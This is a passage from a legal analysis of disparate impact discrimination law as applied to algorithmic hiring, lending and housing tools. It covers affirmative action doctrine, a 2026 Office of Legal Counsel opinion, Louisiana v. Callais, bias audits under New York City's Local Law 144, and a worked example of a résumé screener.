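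Bent would then justify the constraint as affirmative action. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed Kaiser Aluminum to reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers, who held 1.83% of the skilled jobs at the plant but made up 39% of the local workforce. *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) extended this reasoning to a plan for promoting women. Such a plan must address a marked imbalance in jobs that employers traditionally segregated, avoid unnecessary harm to other workers, and not be used to maintain a racial balance permanently.

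An employer with a balanced workforce could not meet the first condition. Bent proposes relaxing it so that an employer could also act if testing showed that an unconstrained model would probably create a prima facie case of disparate impact. The employer would not have to consider its possible defences, although *Ricci* requires this once a test has taken place. For support, Bent cites EEOC guidelines that allow affirmative action in response to a practice's likely effects.

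Kim argues that this approach concedes too much. Affirmative action needs a justification because it involves disparate treatment, so a court should first ask whether the designer has treated anyone differently because of race. In *Duffy v. Wolle* (1997), an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a more diverse pool. A federal appeals court held that a white man who had wanted the job did not suffer discrimination by facing more competition. Kim thinks many changes to a model are similar because they alter people's chances without selecting anyone by race.

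Kim also doubts that deleting a constraint shows what would otherwise have happened, because there is no single correct model to return to. Removing one person from the training data can change the result for someone else. The lender's current model approves at least 80 white applicants whom the alternative rejects, but another version of the current model might have rejected some of them too.

This reply is strongest when the lender chooses among many models, none of which it was required to use. It is weaker when the lender adds a fairness penalty to a model, because an expert can retrain the model with the same data and random draws but the penalty set to zero, and identify exactly who loses a loan because of the penalty. The lender could still say it would never have used the version without the penalty, but a court may not be persuaded if the lender was using that version last month.

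Hellman (2020) also argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that the law is less of an obstacle than many designers assume. Hellman distinguishes different thresholds, such as the lender's cutoffs of 66 and 70, from different tracks, which use a protected trait to decide how other information should count. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending among white defendants but only poorly among Black defendants. A model without race would penalize everyone equally for unstable housing, while a model with race could give it less weight for Black defendants.

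Kim agrees that such a model need not be disparate treatment, because its effect depends on a person's housing as well as race and may help some people in each group and hurt others. The argument is attractive when the extra information makes predictions more accurate for everyone. But two people with the same housing and records could get different scores because of race. A Black borrower whose interest rate rose because the lender added race would have an obvious complaint, even if the new rate matched the risk more closely.

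Public bodies face a further obstacle because the Constitution's equal protection guarantee binds them directly. Courts apply strict scrutiny to a government's racial classifications, so the government must show a compelling interest and use race no more than necessary. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) warned that courts would probably treat many fairness techniques as affirmative action. The Supreme Court had already rejected fixed numerical weights for race in university admissions, and a model produces weights of that kind. Ho and Xiang looked for a way forward in government contracting, where, according to Stanford HAI, the law had long permitted explicit preferences.

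### Can the aim alone make a neutral choice unlawful?

The Supreme Court became more hostile to race-conscious decisions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which rejected the direct use of applicants' race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Office of Legal Counsel went further in its June 2026 opinion on Title VII, saying that even a neutral act is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance, because it harms "the members of the racial group who are balanced down".

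The opinion does not discuss algorithms, but its reasoning would cover the lender that trains 1,000 models without race and picks the one with the smallest gap. It would also cover Bent's suggestion that a public employer could adjust for neighbourhood instead of race. The Office rejects the EEOC guidelines Bent relies on and doubts that *Weber* and *Johnson* are still good law after the Court's recent decisions. At a minimum, it would limit race-based decisions to remedying specific past discrimination. Bent's defence of race-aware design is therefore much weaker than it was in 2020, although the Supreme Court has not overruled *Weber* or *Johnson*.

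The Office's broad statement about neutral acts has less support than its objections to explicit preferences. The Office cites a 2026 voting rights case about government decisions in which race played a role, and Justice Alito's dissent when the Court declined to hear a challenge to a Virginia school board's admissions policy. Earlier cases support the opposite view. Texas guaranteed university places to the top 10% of students at each high school to increase racial diversity, and no justice questioned that plan when the Court considered the university's admissions in 2016. Even Justice Scalia, a firm opponent of racial preferences, wrote in 1989 that a state could help undo past discrimination by favouring small or new businesses.

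Hellman replies in *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* that equal protection contains two separate rules. Governments may not treat people differently by race, and they may not act in order to harm a group. Hellman argues that people who think a neutral policy becomes unlawful because it aims at diversity mistakenly combine the two. A school that recruits from every neighbourhood, for example, does not sort students by race or set out to hurt anyone. The Office would answer that when places are limited, helping one group necessarily disadvantages another, but the same is true of removing any unjustified barrier, including Duke Power's diploma rule.

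The Office's position also conflicts with its own account of disparate impact. Under that account, an employer is still liable if it refuses an alternative that works equally well and has a smaller unequal effect. Yet an employer that adopts the alternative to avoid liability is trying to change a racial outcome, which the Office calls intentional discrimination. *Ricci* would protect an employer with a strong basis in evidence for expecting liability, but the Court left open whether meeting that standard is enough under the Constitution.

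For now, a firm's reasons for changing its model may matter as much as its method. The lender's alternative originally earned $10,800 more than the current model, so the lender could adopt it for profit and have a good answer to a claim that race was the reason. If the borrowers took smaller loans, the same model would earn $46,000 less. The lender would then struggle to give any reason for switching except the 120 additional Black borrowers, and in the Office's view that reason would make the switch unlawful.

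## Are algorithms easier or harder to challenge than people?

Arguments about alternatives and redesign start only after someone has measured a disparity. Scholars disagree about whether disparities are easier to measure when software makes the decisions than when managers do. In September 2026, the *Stanford Law Review Online* published two essays on the question, one expressing optimism and the other concern.

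### Why software might be easier to challenge

An expert can often rerun a software decision with one fact changed, which nobody could do when supervisors at a Texas bank refused to promote Clara Watson. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms leave a record that others can examine.

Kim and Eisler argue that disparate impact law is better suited to algorithms than to human decision-makers. A manager's view of a résumé may depend on the time of day or on which résumé came before it, whereas a program applies the same criteria, with the same weights, to everyone. An expert can run the program on a large group of applicants, compare the results by race and test whether any gap is statistically significant.

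Consistency helps less with the statistics than this suggests. The z-test uses only selection rates and numbers of applicants, so it works just as well on managers' decisions. Consistency helps more with proving causation. The plaintiffs in *Dukes* could not point to one practice behind thousands of managers' decisions. Kim and Eisler think an algorithm is such a practice, and they cite the ruling that treated Workday's recommendation system as a unified policy, though the ruling is preliminary.

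Experts can also alter a program, for example by removing a feature or retraining the model on better data, then run it again and measure how the disparity changes. Nobody can redesign how a manager thinks. Finally, Kim and Eisler call algorithms "flat". A manager's decision mixes official criteria, unconscious bias, workplace culture and mood. A neural network may have billions of parameters, but it is a single process with defined inputs and outputs, so plaintiffs can measure its effects without explaining how it works.

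### Why it might be harder

In *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems*, Ajunwa (2021) argues that automation makes discrimination in hiring easier to commit and harder to see. Vendors can also use intellectual property law to keep outsiders from examining their systems. Alcorn adds that opaque models make causation difficult to prove, that buying software from a vendor makes it unclear who is responsible, and that trade secrets make it harder to prove a less discriminatory alternative.

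In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) worry less about secrecy than about plaintiffs finding a disparity and still losing. The barriers first challenged under civil rights law often hurt employers too. Duke Power's diploma rule kept out people who could have done the work, so removing it could make hiring both fairer and more accurate. But a model that learns from real inequalities in wealth or schooling may produce more unequal results as it becomes more accurate.

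They also argue that an algorithm rarely has one "adverse impact", because measures of fairness conflict. Suppose 60% of a lender's white applicants and 40% of its Black applicants would repay a loan. In both groups, its model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default. The error rates are equal, yet the lender approves 56% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, and 14% of approved white borrowers and 27% of approved Black borrowers default. Equalising the approval rates would make the error rates unequal.

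This problem is smaller at the start of a claim than Banks and colleagues imply, because the prima facie case concerns selection rates. It becomes serious when a plaintiff proposes an alternative that narrows the gap in approval rates but wrongly rejects more creditworthy people from one group. The statutes do not specify which of these effects should count.

Models may also disadvantage groups that no statute names, such as people who use a particular web browser or whose apartment numbers fit some pattern. The law does not protect these groups, whether a model or a person makes the decision. If such a group overlaps with a protected one, plaintiffs can still measure the effect on the protected group.

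### How stable is the thing being tested?

The hopeful argument assumes that an expert can rerun the system that made the decision. Large language models may give different answers to the same question, but Kim and Eisler reply that the answers come from a fixed distribution, so the overall pattern is stable. Running the model many times does solve much of this problem. If a model recommends an applicant 60% of the time, 1,000 runs will usually estimate that rate to within about three percentage points. But the pattern is stable only for one model, one prompt and one kind of résumé. The two audits of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, used different questions and résumés and found opposite preferences between men and women. An expert who does not have the employer's prompt may therefore get consistent results that differ from the employer's.

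Retraining makes it harder to recover the version of a system that made a particular decision. A person rejected in March needs the March model to challenge the decision, but the vendor may have replaced it in April. Chien and colleagues want researchers to develop ways to reconstruct old versions from code fragments and deployment logs, which suggests that the surviving records can be poor.

Frequent retraining also complicates the statistics. The employer in the earlier example selected 18 of 60 men and 9 of 40 women, a difference with a z of only 0.83. If it had the same results every month for three years, the combined z would be about 5. But if it retrained the model each month, it could argue that it had used 36 different practices, none with a significant effect. A plaintiff would answer that the practice was the training method, which stayed the same. Vendors whose customers each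 configure the software can make a similar argument, as Workday has.

Human review brings back some of the inconsistency that software was supposed to remove. Suppose a tool gives a high rating to 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.8. If recruiters interview 60% of people with high ratings and 10% of everyone else, they will interview 35% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.86. If they give the ratings less weight and interview 40% of people with high ratings and 30% of everyone else, the ratio rises to 0.97. The same software can therefore lead to a much larger disparity at one company than at another, and rerunning the model alone cannot show how large the disparity is at either. Banks and colleagues expect human and automated decisions to become hard to separate.

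A system can be layered even if each model in it is flat. Chien and colleagues use the term "cascading algorithmic bias" for disparities that pass from one score into another. In the SafeRent case, the tenants objected partly because the company's score used a credit score. To explain the disparity fully, an investigator would have had to examine two companies' models. The tenants could avoid that by challenging the final score, but they would need more information to propose a better one.

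### Whom does opacity hurt?

A system can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret or because even its developers cannot explain it, and these two kinds of opacity affect a claim differently.

Secrecy hurts plaintiffs most at the first step of a disparate impact case, where they need selection rates by group. A model that no one can explain is less of an obstacle at that step, unless the court makes plaintiffs identify the feature responsible for the disparity instead of letting them challenge the whole score.

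At the second step, the employer must justify the practice. Kim and Eisler argue that a company that cannot explain its model will struggle to show that the model is job related. That depends on whether the court accepts correlation alone, which an employer can calculate without looking inside the model. Only a stricter standard, such as Pauline Kim's 2017 proposal, would put an employer at a serious disadvantage for using a model it cannot explain.

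Secrecy has hurt a defendant in a case about due process rather than disparate impact. Houston's school district used a vendor's secret scoring system to help decide which teachers to discipline or promote. According to OnLabor, a labour law blog, a court held that this violated due process because teachers could not check or reproduce their scores. Due process binds public bodies, so an applicant rejected by a private company could not rely on the ruling.

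At the third step, both kinds of opacity favour the defendant again, because they make a less discriminatory model harder to find.

### Why there are few claims

Chien and colleagues searched court databases, agency records and the web up to May 2025 and found 15 American enforcement actions over algorithmic discrimination. These included both lawsuits and complaints to regulators, and covered jobs, housing, insurance, advertising and parole. They warn that scattered records make a full count impossible. Even so, 15 is very few compared with the hundreds of millions of applications that one vendor's software processes each year.

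One reason algorithms can be harder to challenge than people is that applicants often do not know that software assessed them, let alone which program in a chain rejected them. The Black workers at Dan River knew about the diploma rule and could see who held the better jobs. Someone who applies online sees a rejection or hears nothing, and cannot compare results with the other applicants. Kim and Eisler argue that the cases that surface are therefore unusually conspicuous. Derek Mobley, for example, noticed an unbroken run of rejections. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC case alleging that its software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Applicants would not see such a clear pattern if a model lowered their group's chances by a few percentage points.

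Chien and colleagues report that companies often give incomplete or inconsistent information even to investigators with legal power to demand records, either because the companies documented their systems badly or because they are holding something back.

Kim and Eisler conclude from this that the obstacle is "informational, not legal", but that separates the two too sharply. Legal rules decide what information plaintiffs can get. In the Workday case, attorney-client privilege kept the company's bias tests from the plaintiffs. Disparate impact suits were also scarce before employers adopted these tools, so better information would not remove every obstacle. Kim and Eisler are right that software is easier to test than a manager's judgment, but the party best able to test it is the one that holds the model and the applicants' records, usually the defendant.

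Consumer reporting law might help applicants see more. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which tests whether an applicant score counts as a consumer report. If it does, vendors would have to give applicants some of the disclosures that credit bureaus must give borrowers.

### Testers and outcome reports

Civil rights groups have long sent testers to apply for homes they do not intend to rent. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a tester who received false information about available housing could sue under the Fair Housing Act. Kim and Eisler propose testing algorithms the same way, with made-up applicants. They cite *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), in which a federal court found that using fictitious profiles in an audit does not violate the main federal computer crime law, even if it breaks a website's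 terms of service.

Testers can detect whether a system responds to a name or an age, but they are much less useful for finding disparate impact. Like the experiments with names on résumés, matched profiles would miss a gap that comes from postcodes or work histories. To find such a gap, testers would have to submit profiles with the same mix of postcodes and jobs as the real applicants of each race, and they don't know that mix. They would also usually see only the employer's reply, not the score. A tester who was lied to about a vacancy has a clearer personal injury than one whose imaginary résumé got a low score. Kim and Eisler acknowledge that in 2021 the Supreme Court made it harder to sue over statutory violations without a concrete injury.

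Mandatory outcome reports would address the problem more directly. Kim and Eisler want employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms to report results by protected group. Their proposal is modeled on the workforce reports that large employers file with the EEOC, though the government now proposes to end those reports. Mortgage lending shows that reporting can work. According to Chien and colleagues, the research that borrowers cited against Navy Federal came from the National Credit Union Administration, a federal regulator that had studied lenders' public reports from 2020 and 2021.

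Reports would be less reliable in hiring, where many applicants do not state their race. They would also have to cover each job separately, because a good overall ratio can hide an adverse impact in individual positions, as it did at pymetrics.

A right to audit could go further. Kim and Eisler would let regulators demand aggregate results but not source code, which would protect trade secrets but might not be enough to identify an alternative. Ajunwa proposes that employers audit themselves and store demographic data where the people making decisions cannot see it. Under a proposal described in The Regulatory Review's *Combatting Discrimination in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), the EEOC would check and certify hiring systems before companies used them. The EEOC is unlikely to take on that job while it is trying to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, but Ajunwa also suggests a non-governmental auditor.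 Alcorn would require logs, human review and a new audit after any material change to the model, which would help when the version being challenged no longer exists.

### New York City's experiment

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless the tools have had an independent bias audit in the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

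Auditors report each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool produces scores, they use the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. Employers can keep using a tool no matter how low the ratio is. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so its audits would provide no evidence on two of Mobley's main claims.

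Many employers can avoid the law altogether. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight seems to be exempt.

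In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues found 13 distinct audit reports. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool is covered, so a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The paper's title refers to this uncertainty. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although more than 98% use software to track applicants. Some companies posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the previous year's results.

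Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. But few of the audits would let an applicant build a case. In 62% of all the audits, the researchers could not tell which jobs the tool was for. Auditors may combine data from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. The law allows test data when an auditor lacks enough real data, and in at least one audit the applicants' scores came from a random number generator.

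The median is also a poor substitute for an employer's actual cutoff. NYCLU, the New York affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union, gives the example of one employer that interviews anyone who scores above five and another that requires at least nine. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median. The audit's ratio would be a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 140 of them are men, the ratio is 0.43.

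Missing data create more doubt. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Suppose 90 of 200 Black applicants advance, a rate of 45%, compared with 50% of white applicants, so the reported ratio is 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all of them were Black, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 30%, if none of them advanced, to 63%, if all of them did, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27. Where the researchers could do this calculation, 70% of the ratios might have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same demographic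 mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

New York City relied on complaints to find violations of its law on AI hiring tools, but applicants can hardly complain about a tool they have not heard of. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received no complaints by September 2024. In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

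The state comptroller called the enforcement ineffective in December 2025. The comptroller's staff made test complaints through the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, DLA Piper reports. All 32 had published an audit, so they had at least tried to comply.

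The department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Those refusals leave the main weakness in place. The department now has Sam Levine as its new commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). More inspectors could find employers that publish no audit or a careless one, but they could not make a pooled audit describe a particular employer's hiring, because the law allows pooling.

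## Is disparate impact liability constitutional?

New York City makes employers publish the disparities their tools produce but lets them keep using the tools. Title VII goes further by making employers liable for disparities they cannot justify. The federal government now argues that the Constitution forbids such liability unless the disparity points to intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court addressed the reverse question in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), holding that a racial disparity alone does not make a government action unconstitutional.

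*Davis* concerned a test of verbal skills that the police department in Washington, D.C., gave to recruits. Black applicants failed it about four times as often as white applicants, and two of them challenged it under the Constitution. An appeals court borrowed the rule from *Griggs* and required the department to justify the test. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that official acts with unequal racial effects violate equal protection only if they have a discriminatory purpose. As *Racial Justice in the Age of Diversity* recounts, Justice White, writing for the Court, feared that the opposite rule might invalidate a whole range of tax, welfare and licensing laws that burden poor people, and so the average Black person, more than richer white people.

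The Constitution therefore does not require disparate impact liability. White seemed to assume that Congress could still create it, because he left any extension of the *Griggs* rule to legislation. Chemerinsky (2026) points out in *The assault on civil rights* that statutes can protect more than the Constitution does. A challenger has to show that disparate impact liability requires someone to do what the Constitution forbids.

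### Scalia's argument in Ricci

Justice Scalia made that argument in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the case about New Haven's promotion exams. He agreed with the majority but wrote separately that the Court had only postponed a larger conflict. The federal government may not discriminate by race, so he reasoned that it also may not pass laws requiring employers to do so. Disparate impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales", he wrote, because it often makes employers examine the racial results of their policies and then act because of those results. He accepted that the law does not demand quotas, but he thought an employer that designed its hiring to reach the same numbers without a quota would still be discriminating.

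The government now relies on Scalia's suggestion that the law might survive as a tool to "smoke out" hidden intent, but he doubted that this fitted the statute. He observed that Title VII gives employers no good-faith defence, perhaps not even when their hiring standards are also entirely reasonable. He also left the outcome open. *The War between Disparate Impact and Equal Protection* (2009) quotes his prediction of a "war" between the two, which ends with a call to think about how "to make peace between them".

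In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the majority took up part of Scalia's concern but upheld disparate impact claims in housing. Justice Kennedy warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions, so he insisted on strict proof of causation. He wrote that disparate impact liability had "always been properly limited" in ways that avoided those questions.

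### Louisiana v. Callais

*Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a Supreme Court case about section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, made the challenge much stronger. In 1980, four justices had read that section to require proof of a discriminatory purpose. Congress responded in 1982 by extending it to voting practices that result in unequal opportunity, much as it later responded to *Wards Cove*.

In 2022 a federal judge held that Louisiana's new congressional map probably violated section 2 of the Voting Rights Act because it lacked a second majority-Black district. The state then drew one that stretched about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge, and other voters sued over the use of race. The Supreme Court ruled for them 6–3 on 29 April 2026. Justice Alito wrote for the majority that section 2 had never required the second district, so it could not justify the state's use of race in drawing it.

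Alito reasoned that the Fifteenth Amendment, which protects the right to vote, bans only intentional racial discrimination. Congress may enforce that ban but may not change what it covers, so a law against "mere disparate impact" would exceed its power. On this reading, section 2 applies only when the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination, although a court does not have to find that anyone intended it. Alito's example was a state whose mapping software produces many maps with majority-minority districts. If the state rejects them all and cannot give a legitimate reason, a court may infer a racial motive. Plaintiffs who offer their own map may not use race to draw it, and the map must meet all the state's lawful goals, including partisan ones.

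Two arguments from *Callais* could apply to employment. One concerns the limits of Congress's power, but it fits employment law poorly. Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that Title VII also rests on the Commerce Clause, the power to regulate interstate business (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026). Congress does not have to tie a commercial regulation to a constitutional violation. The argument is stronger against state employers, because Congress can generally let people sue states for money only when it is enforcing the Fourteenth Amendment.

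The other argument is that section 2, as courts had applied it, pushed Louisiana into sorting voters by race. This is Scalia's argument again, and it does not depend on which power Congress used, because even a commercial regulation may not require racial discrimination.

### What the June 2026 opinion says

Six weeks after *Callais*, on 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel applied this reasoning to Title VII. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas had asked whether the disparate impact provisions were constitutional as currently interpreted, particularly by her agency. The Office answered that they were not. It relied on constitutional avoidance, the practice of reading a statute in a way that keeps it constitutional if the words reasonably allow, and did not declare section 703(k) void. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the Office also called on the Supreme Court to "update"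 *Griggs* as *Callais* updated *Gingles*, the 1986 decision that had governed claims under section 2.

The Office claims that nearly every job requirement has an unequal effect on some group. It argues that if employers must run expensive studies to defend ordinary requirements, many will find it safer to adjust their results by race. The Office concludes that Title VII must reach only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and it sets three limits to achieve this.

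**Business necessity becomes easy to show.** A practice only has to be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The Office presumes that background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements are job related. An employer risks liability only if its practice is arbitrary and has no plausible connection to the job.

**Plaintiffs must prove strict causation.** They must plead facts showing that the challenged practice caused the disparity, and later prove it. Disparities caused by the employer's other practices or by factors outside the company do not count.

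The alternative must serve the employer's goals equally well once cost and other burdens are included. If its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer wins.

The Office also rejects the validation rules in the Uniform Guidelines. It counts 34 pieces of information that an employer must document for a criterion study, 25 for a construct study and 19 for a content study. Many employers would also object to this paperwork, but an agency could reduce it without reinterpreting the statute.

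The opinion does not cover age claims because courts do not treat age, unlike race, as a suspect class, meaning a category that triggers the strictest constitutional review. Its reasoning would therefore affect Mobley's race claim in *Mobley v. Workday* but not the age collective.

### How the opinion fits the statute

Constitutional avoidance works only if the statute's text allows the proposed reading, and the opinion is weakest on the text of the 1991 Act. The Act's word "demonstrate" puts the burden of proving business necessity on the employer. A presumption that ordinary requirements are job related moves much of that burden back to the plaintiff, as *Wards Cove* had done. The Office keeps the three steps, but they would protect far fewer workers, so Chemerinsky overstates only slightly when he says the opinion "completely nullifies" the 1991 Act.

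Under section 703(k), a plaintiff wins if the employer either fails to justify the practice or refuses a suitable alternative. The Office describes this rule correctly near the beginning of its opinion, although it adds the words "an equally effective" in brackets when it quotes the passage on alternatives. In its conclusion, however, it calls evidence of such an alternative a prerequisite to any liability. Read literally, this would require a plaintiff to find a better test even when the employer's test had nothing to do with the job. Chemerinsky objects that nothing in the law requires plaintiffs to offer an alternative. He is right about cases in which the employer fails to justify its practice, but he overlooks that a plaintiff must offer an alternative if the employer succeeds.

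The opinion is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, which the Office says it is applying. The Office's list of presumptively job-related requirements includes high school graduation and aptitude tests, both of which Duke Power imposed. Duke Power would probably have won under the opinion's standard, because its general hope of a better workforce sounds like a rational purpose.

The Office doubts the finding that Duke Power had no discriminatory intent. It also points to Chief Justice Burger's reference to Aesop's fable, in which a fox and a stork are offered milk in a vessel that only one of them can use. The Office reads the offer as deliberate exclusion. But Burger used the fable to say that employers must provide a vessel that all applicants can use, which describes a duty to remove barriers regardless of intent.

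### Whom the opinion binds

Lawyers differ on which agencies the opinion binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which requested it. Kim and Eisler note that a later administration can overrule it.

Courts do not have to follow the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion. Jackson Walker's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains that the opinion is legal advice to the executive branch and that judges owe it no deference. Judges have rejected the Office's readings of other statutes. In March 2026, a federal court in California rejected its interpretation of the law that funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to the National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact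 Liability"*.

*DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) reports that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII. The Justice Department announced that businesses could use aptitude tests and background checks without fear of violating Title VII merely because the results differ by group. An employer that relied on that announcement could avoid a federal investigation but still lose a lawsuit brought by a rejected applicant.

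A ruling that disparate impact liability violates equal protection could affect more than Title VII. Equal protection also binds the states, and Watson (2026) argues in *The Coming Collision* that California's disparate impact rules are vulnerable to the same challenge.

### Does liability force employers to use race?

An employer that discovers a disparity can validate the practice, replace it with one that screens people better, or balance the results by race. Only the last clearly involves racial discrimination. *Ricci* and the ban on adjusting test scores already restrict such balancing, and Title VII states that it does not require preferences to correct a statistical imbalance. Kim and Johnson say that the Office of Legal Counsel offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate.

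The Office cites New Haven's decision in *Ricci*, but one case cannot show how common such decisions are. The pressure also depends on cost. If validating a test costs $200,000 and quietly balancing the results costs nothing, some employers will be tempted to do so. This is a good reason to keep validation affordable, but it does not mean any rational purpose should be enough, since a standard between that and the Uniform Guidelines would also relieve the pressure.

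Civil rights groups add that disparate impact law removes barriers for everyone. The National Women's Law Center argues that if an employer drops an irrelevant credit check, white applicants with poor credit benefit along with Black applicants. *Trump's Executive Order*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, points out that the doctrine allows considerable variation in results, and that quotas make little sense outside competitive settings such as hiring. A model that values houses or predicts cancer can be corrected for one family or patient without taking anything from another. The Office's argument is much weaker for such systems, though its opinion is about employment, where positions are usually limited.

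### Considering race and classifying by it

Much of the scholarly defence depends on a distinction between considering race and classifying people by it. A rule that sets different cutoffs for Black and white applicants classifies them by race. An employer that compares selection rates by race and then chooses one test for all applicants has considered race without classifying anyone.

Bagenstos (2016), in *Disparate Impact and the Role of Classification and Motivation in Equal Protection*, interprets *Inclusive Communities* as setting the constitutional limit at racial classification. Kennedy wrote that a housing authority may pursue diversity with race-neutral tools, and that mere awareness of race does not invalidate the attempt. On this view disparate impact law is generally constitutional, because section 703(k) requires employers to justify their practices, not to sort applicants by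 race. The Office of Legal Counsel unintentionally supports this defence by insisting that white people and men can bring disparate impact claims too, because a statute that protects every racial group in the same way is hard to describe as a racial classification.

Bagenstos considered this the best approach consistent with earlier cases but predicted that such a formal line would be unstable. *Callais* suggests that his concern was justified, because it describes strict scrutiny as the usual response when race plays any part in a government decision. The justices also used the phrase "colorblind Constitution" in a June 2026 order about Alabama's electoral maps, according to Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Extend 'Colorblind Constitution' Embrace* (2026). The Office quotes that order. A majority that takes this view may treat an employer's racial motive much as it treats a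 racial cutoff.

The Office cites law professor Richard Primus's *Equal Protection and Disparate Impact* (2003) as support, though Primus concluded there that the tension between the two was real but had not made Title VII's standard unconstitutional. In *The Future of Disparate Impact*, Primus (2010) identified three readings of *Ricci*, only one of which would probably invalidate the doctrine. In *Of Visible Race-Consciousness and Institutional Role* (2015), he thought only the other two remained viable. On the institutional reading, *Ricci* limits what employers may do on their own but not what courts may order. On the visibility reading, a remedy is more vulnerable the more openly it takes account of race.

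A focus on visible victims would usually help an employer that changes its software before scoring anyone. Applicants rejected by the revised model do not know that the old one would have passed them, whereas New Haven's firefighters knew that they had passed and then lost their promotions. But an expert who reran both versions for a lawsuit could identify those applicants and make them as visible as the firefighters were.

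Jacob Eisler's defence, *Racial Gateways*, concentrates on causation. According to Kim and Eisler, it is difficult without intent to give an adequate causal account linking a disparity to a protected trait, and Eisler develops a framework for doing so that is meant to satisfy current equal protection doctrine. They think software makes this easier, because a model has no moral or political agenda of its own to complicate the causal account. This answers an objection about evidence, but it would not satisfy a court that wanted a sign of intent, since measuring a model's effects more cleanly does not show why an employer bought it.

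### One screener under both readings

Suppose a company uses a résumé screener that passes 2,000 of 5,000 white applicants (40%) and 300 of 1,250 Black applicants (24%). The ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate is 0.6, and the gap is more than ten standard deviations. The company bought the screener in good faith, and there is no sign that anyone meant to exclude Black applicants. The screener predicts managers' ratings, which nobody has compared with the work employees do.

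A plaintiff could get past the first step under *Griggs* by showing that the screener produces the gap. Under the Office's reading, the company might answer that the real cause lies outside the company, for example in unequal schooling, though unequal schooling did not excuse Duke Power in *Griggs*.

If the case continues, the result depends on the evidence about the model. In the second and third rows of the table, the company has confirmed that its ratings reflect real performance.

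| Evidence about the screener | *Griggs* and the 1991 Act | Office's reading |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts ratings that nobody has checked | Company probably loses | Company wins |
| It predicts good work; an alternative is slightly less accurate and costs $30,000 | Unsettled | Company wins |
| It predicts good work; the company refuses an equally accurate, free alternative | Company loses | Company loses |
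| It predicts nothing about new employees | Company loses | Company probably loses |

The first row probably matters most in practice. *Albemarle* requires an employer to show that its ratings reflect the job. Under the Office's reading, a link to managers' opinions is enough because it is plausibly useful. In the last row, a plaintiff could meet even the Office's requirement for an alternative, because drawing names at random would work equally well and cost less.

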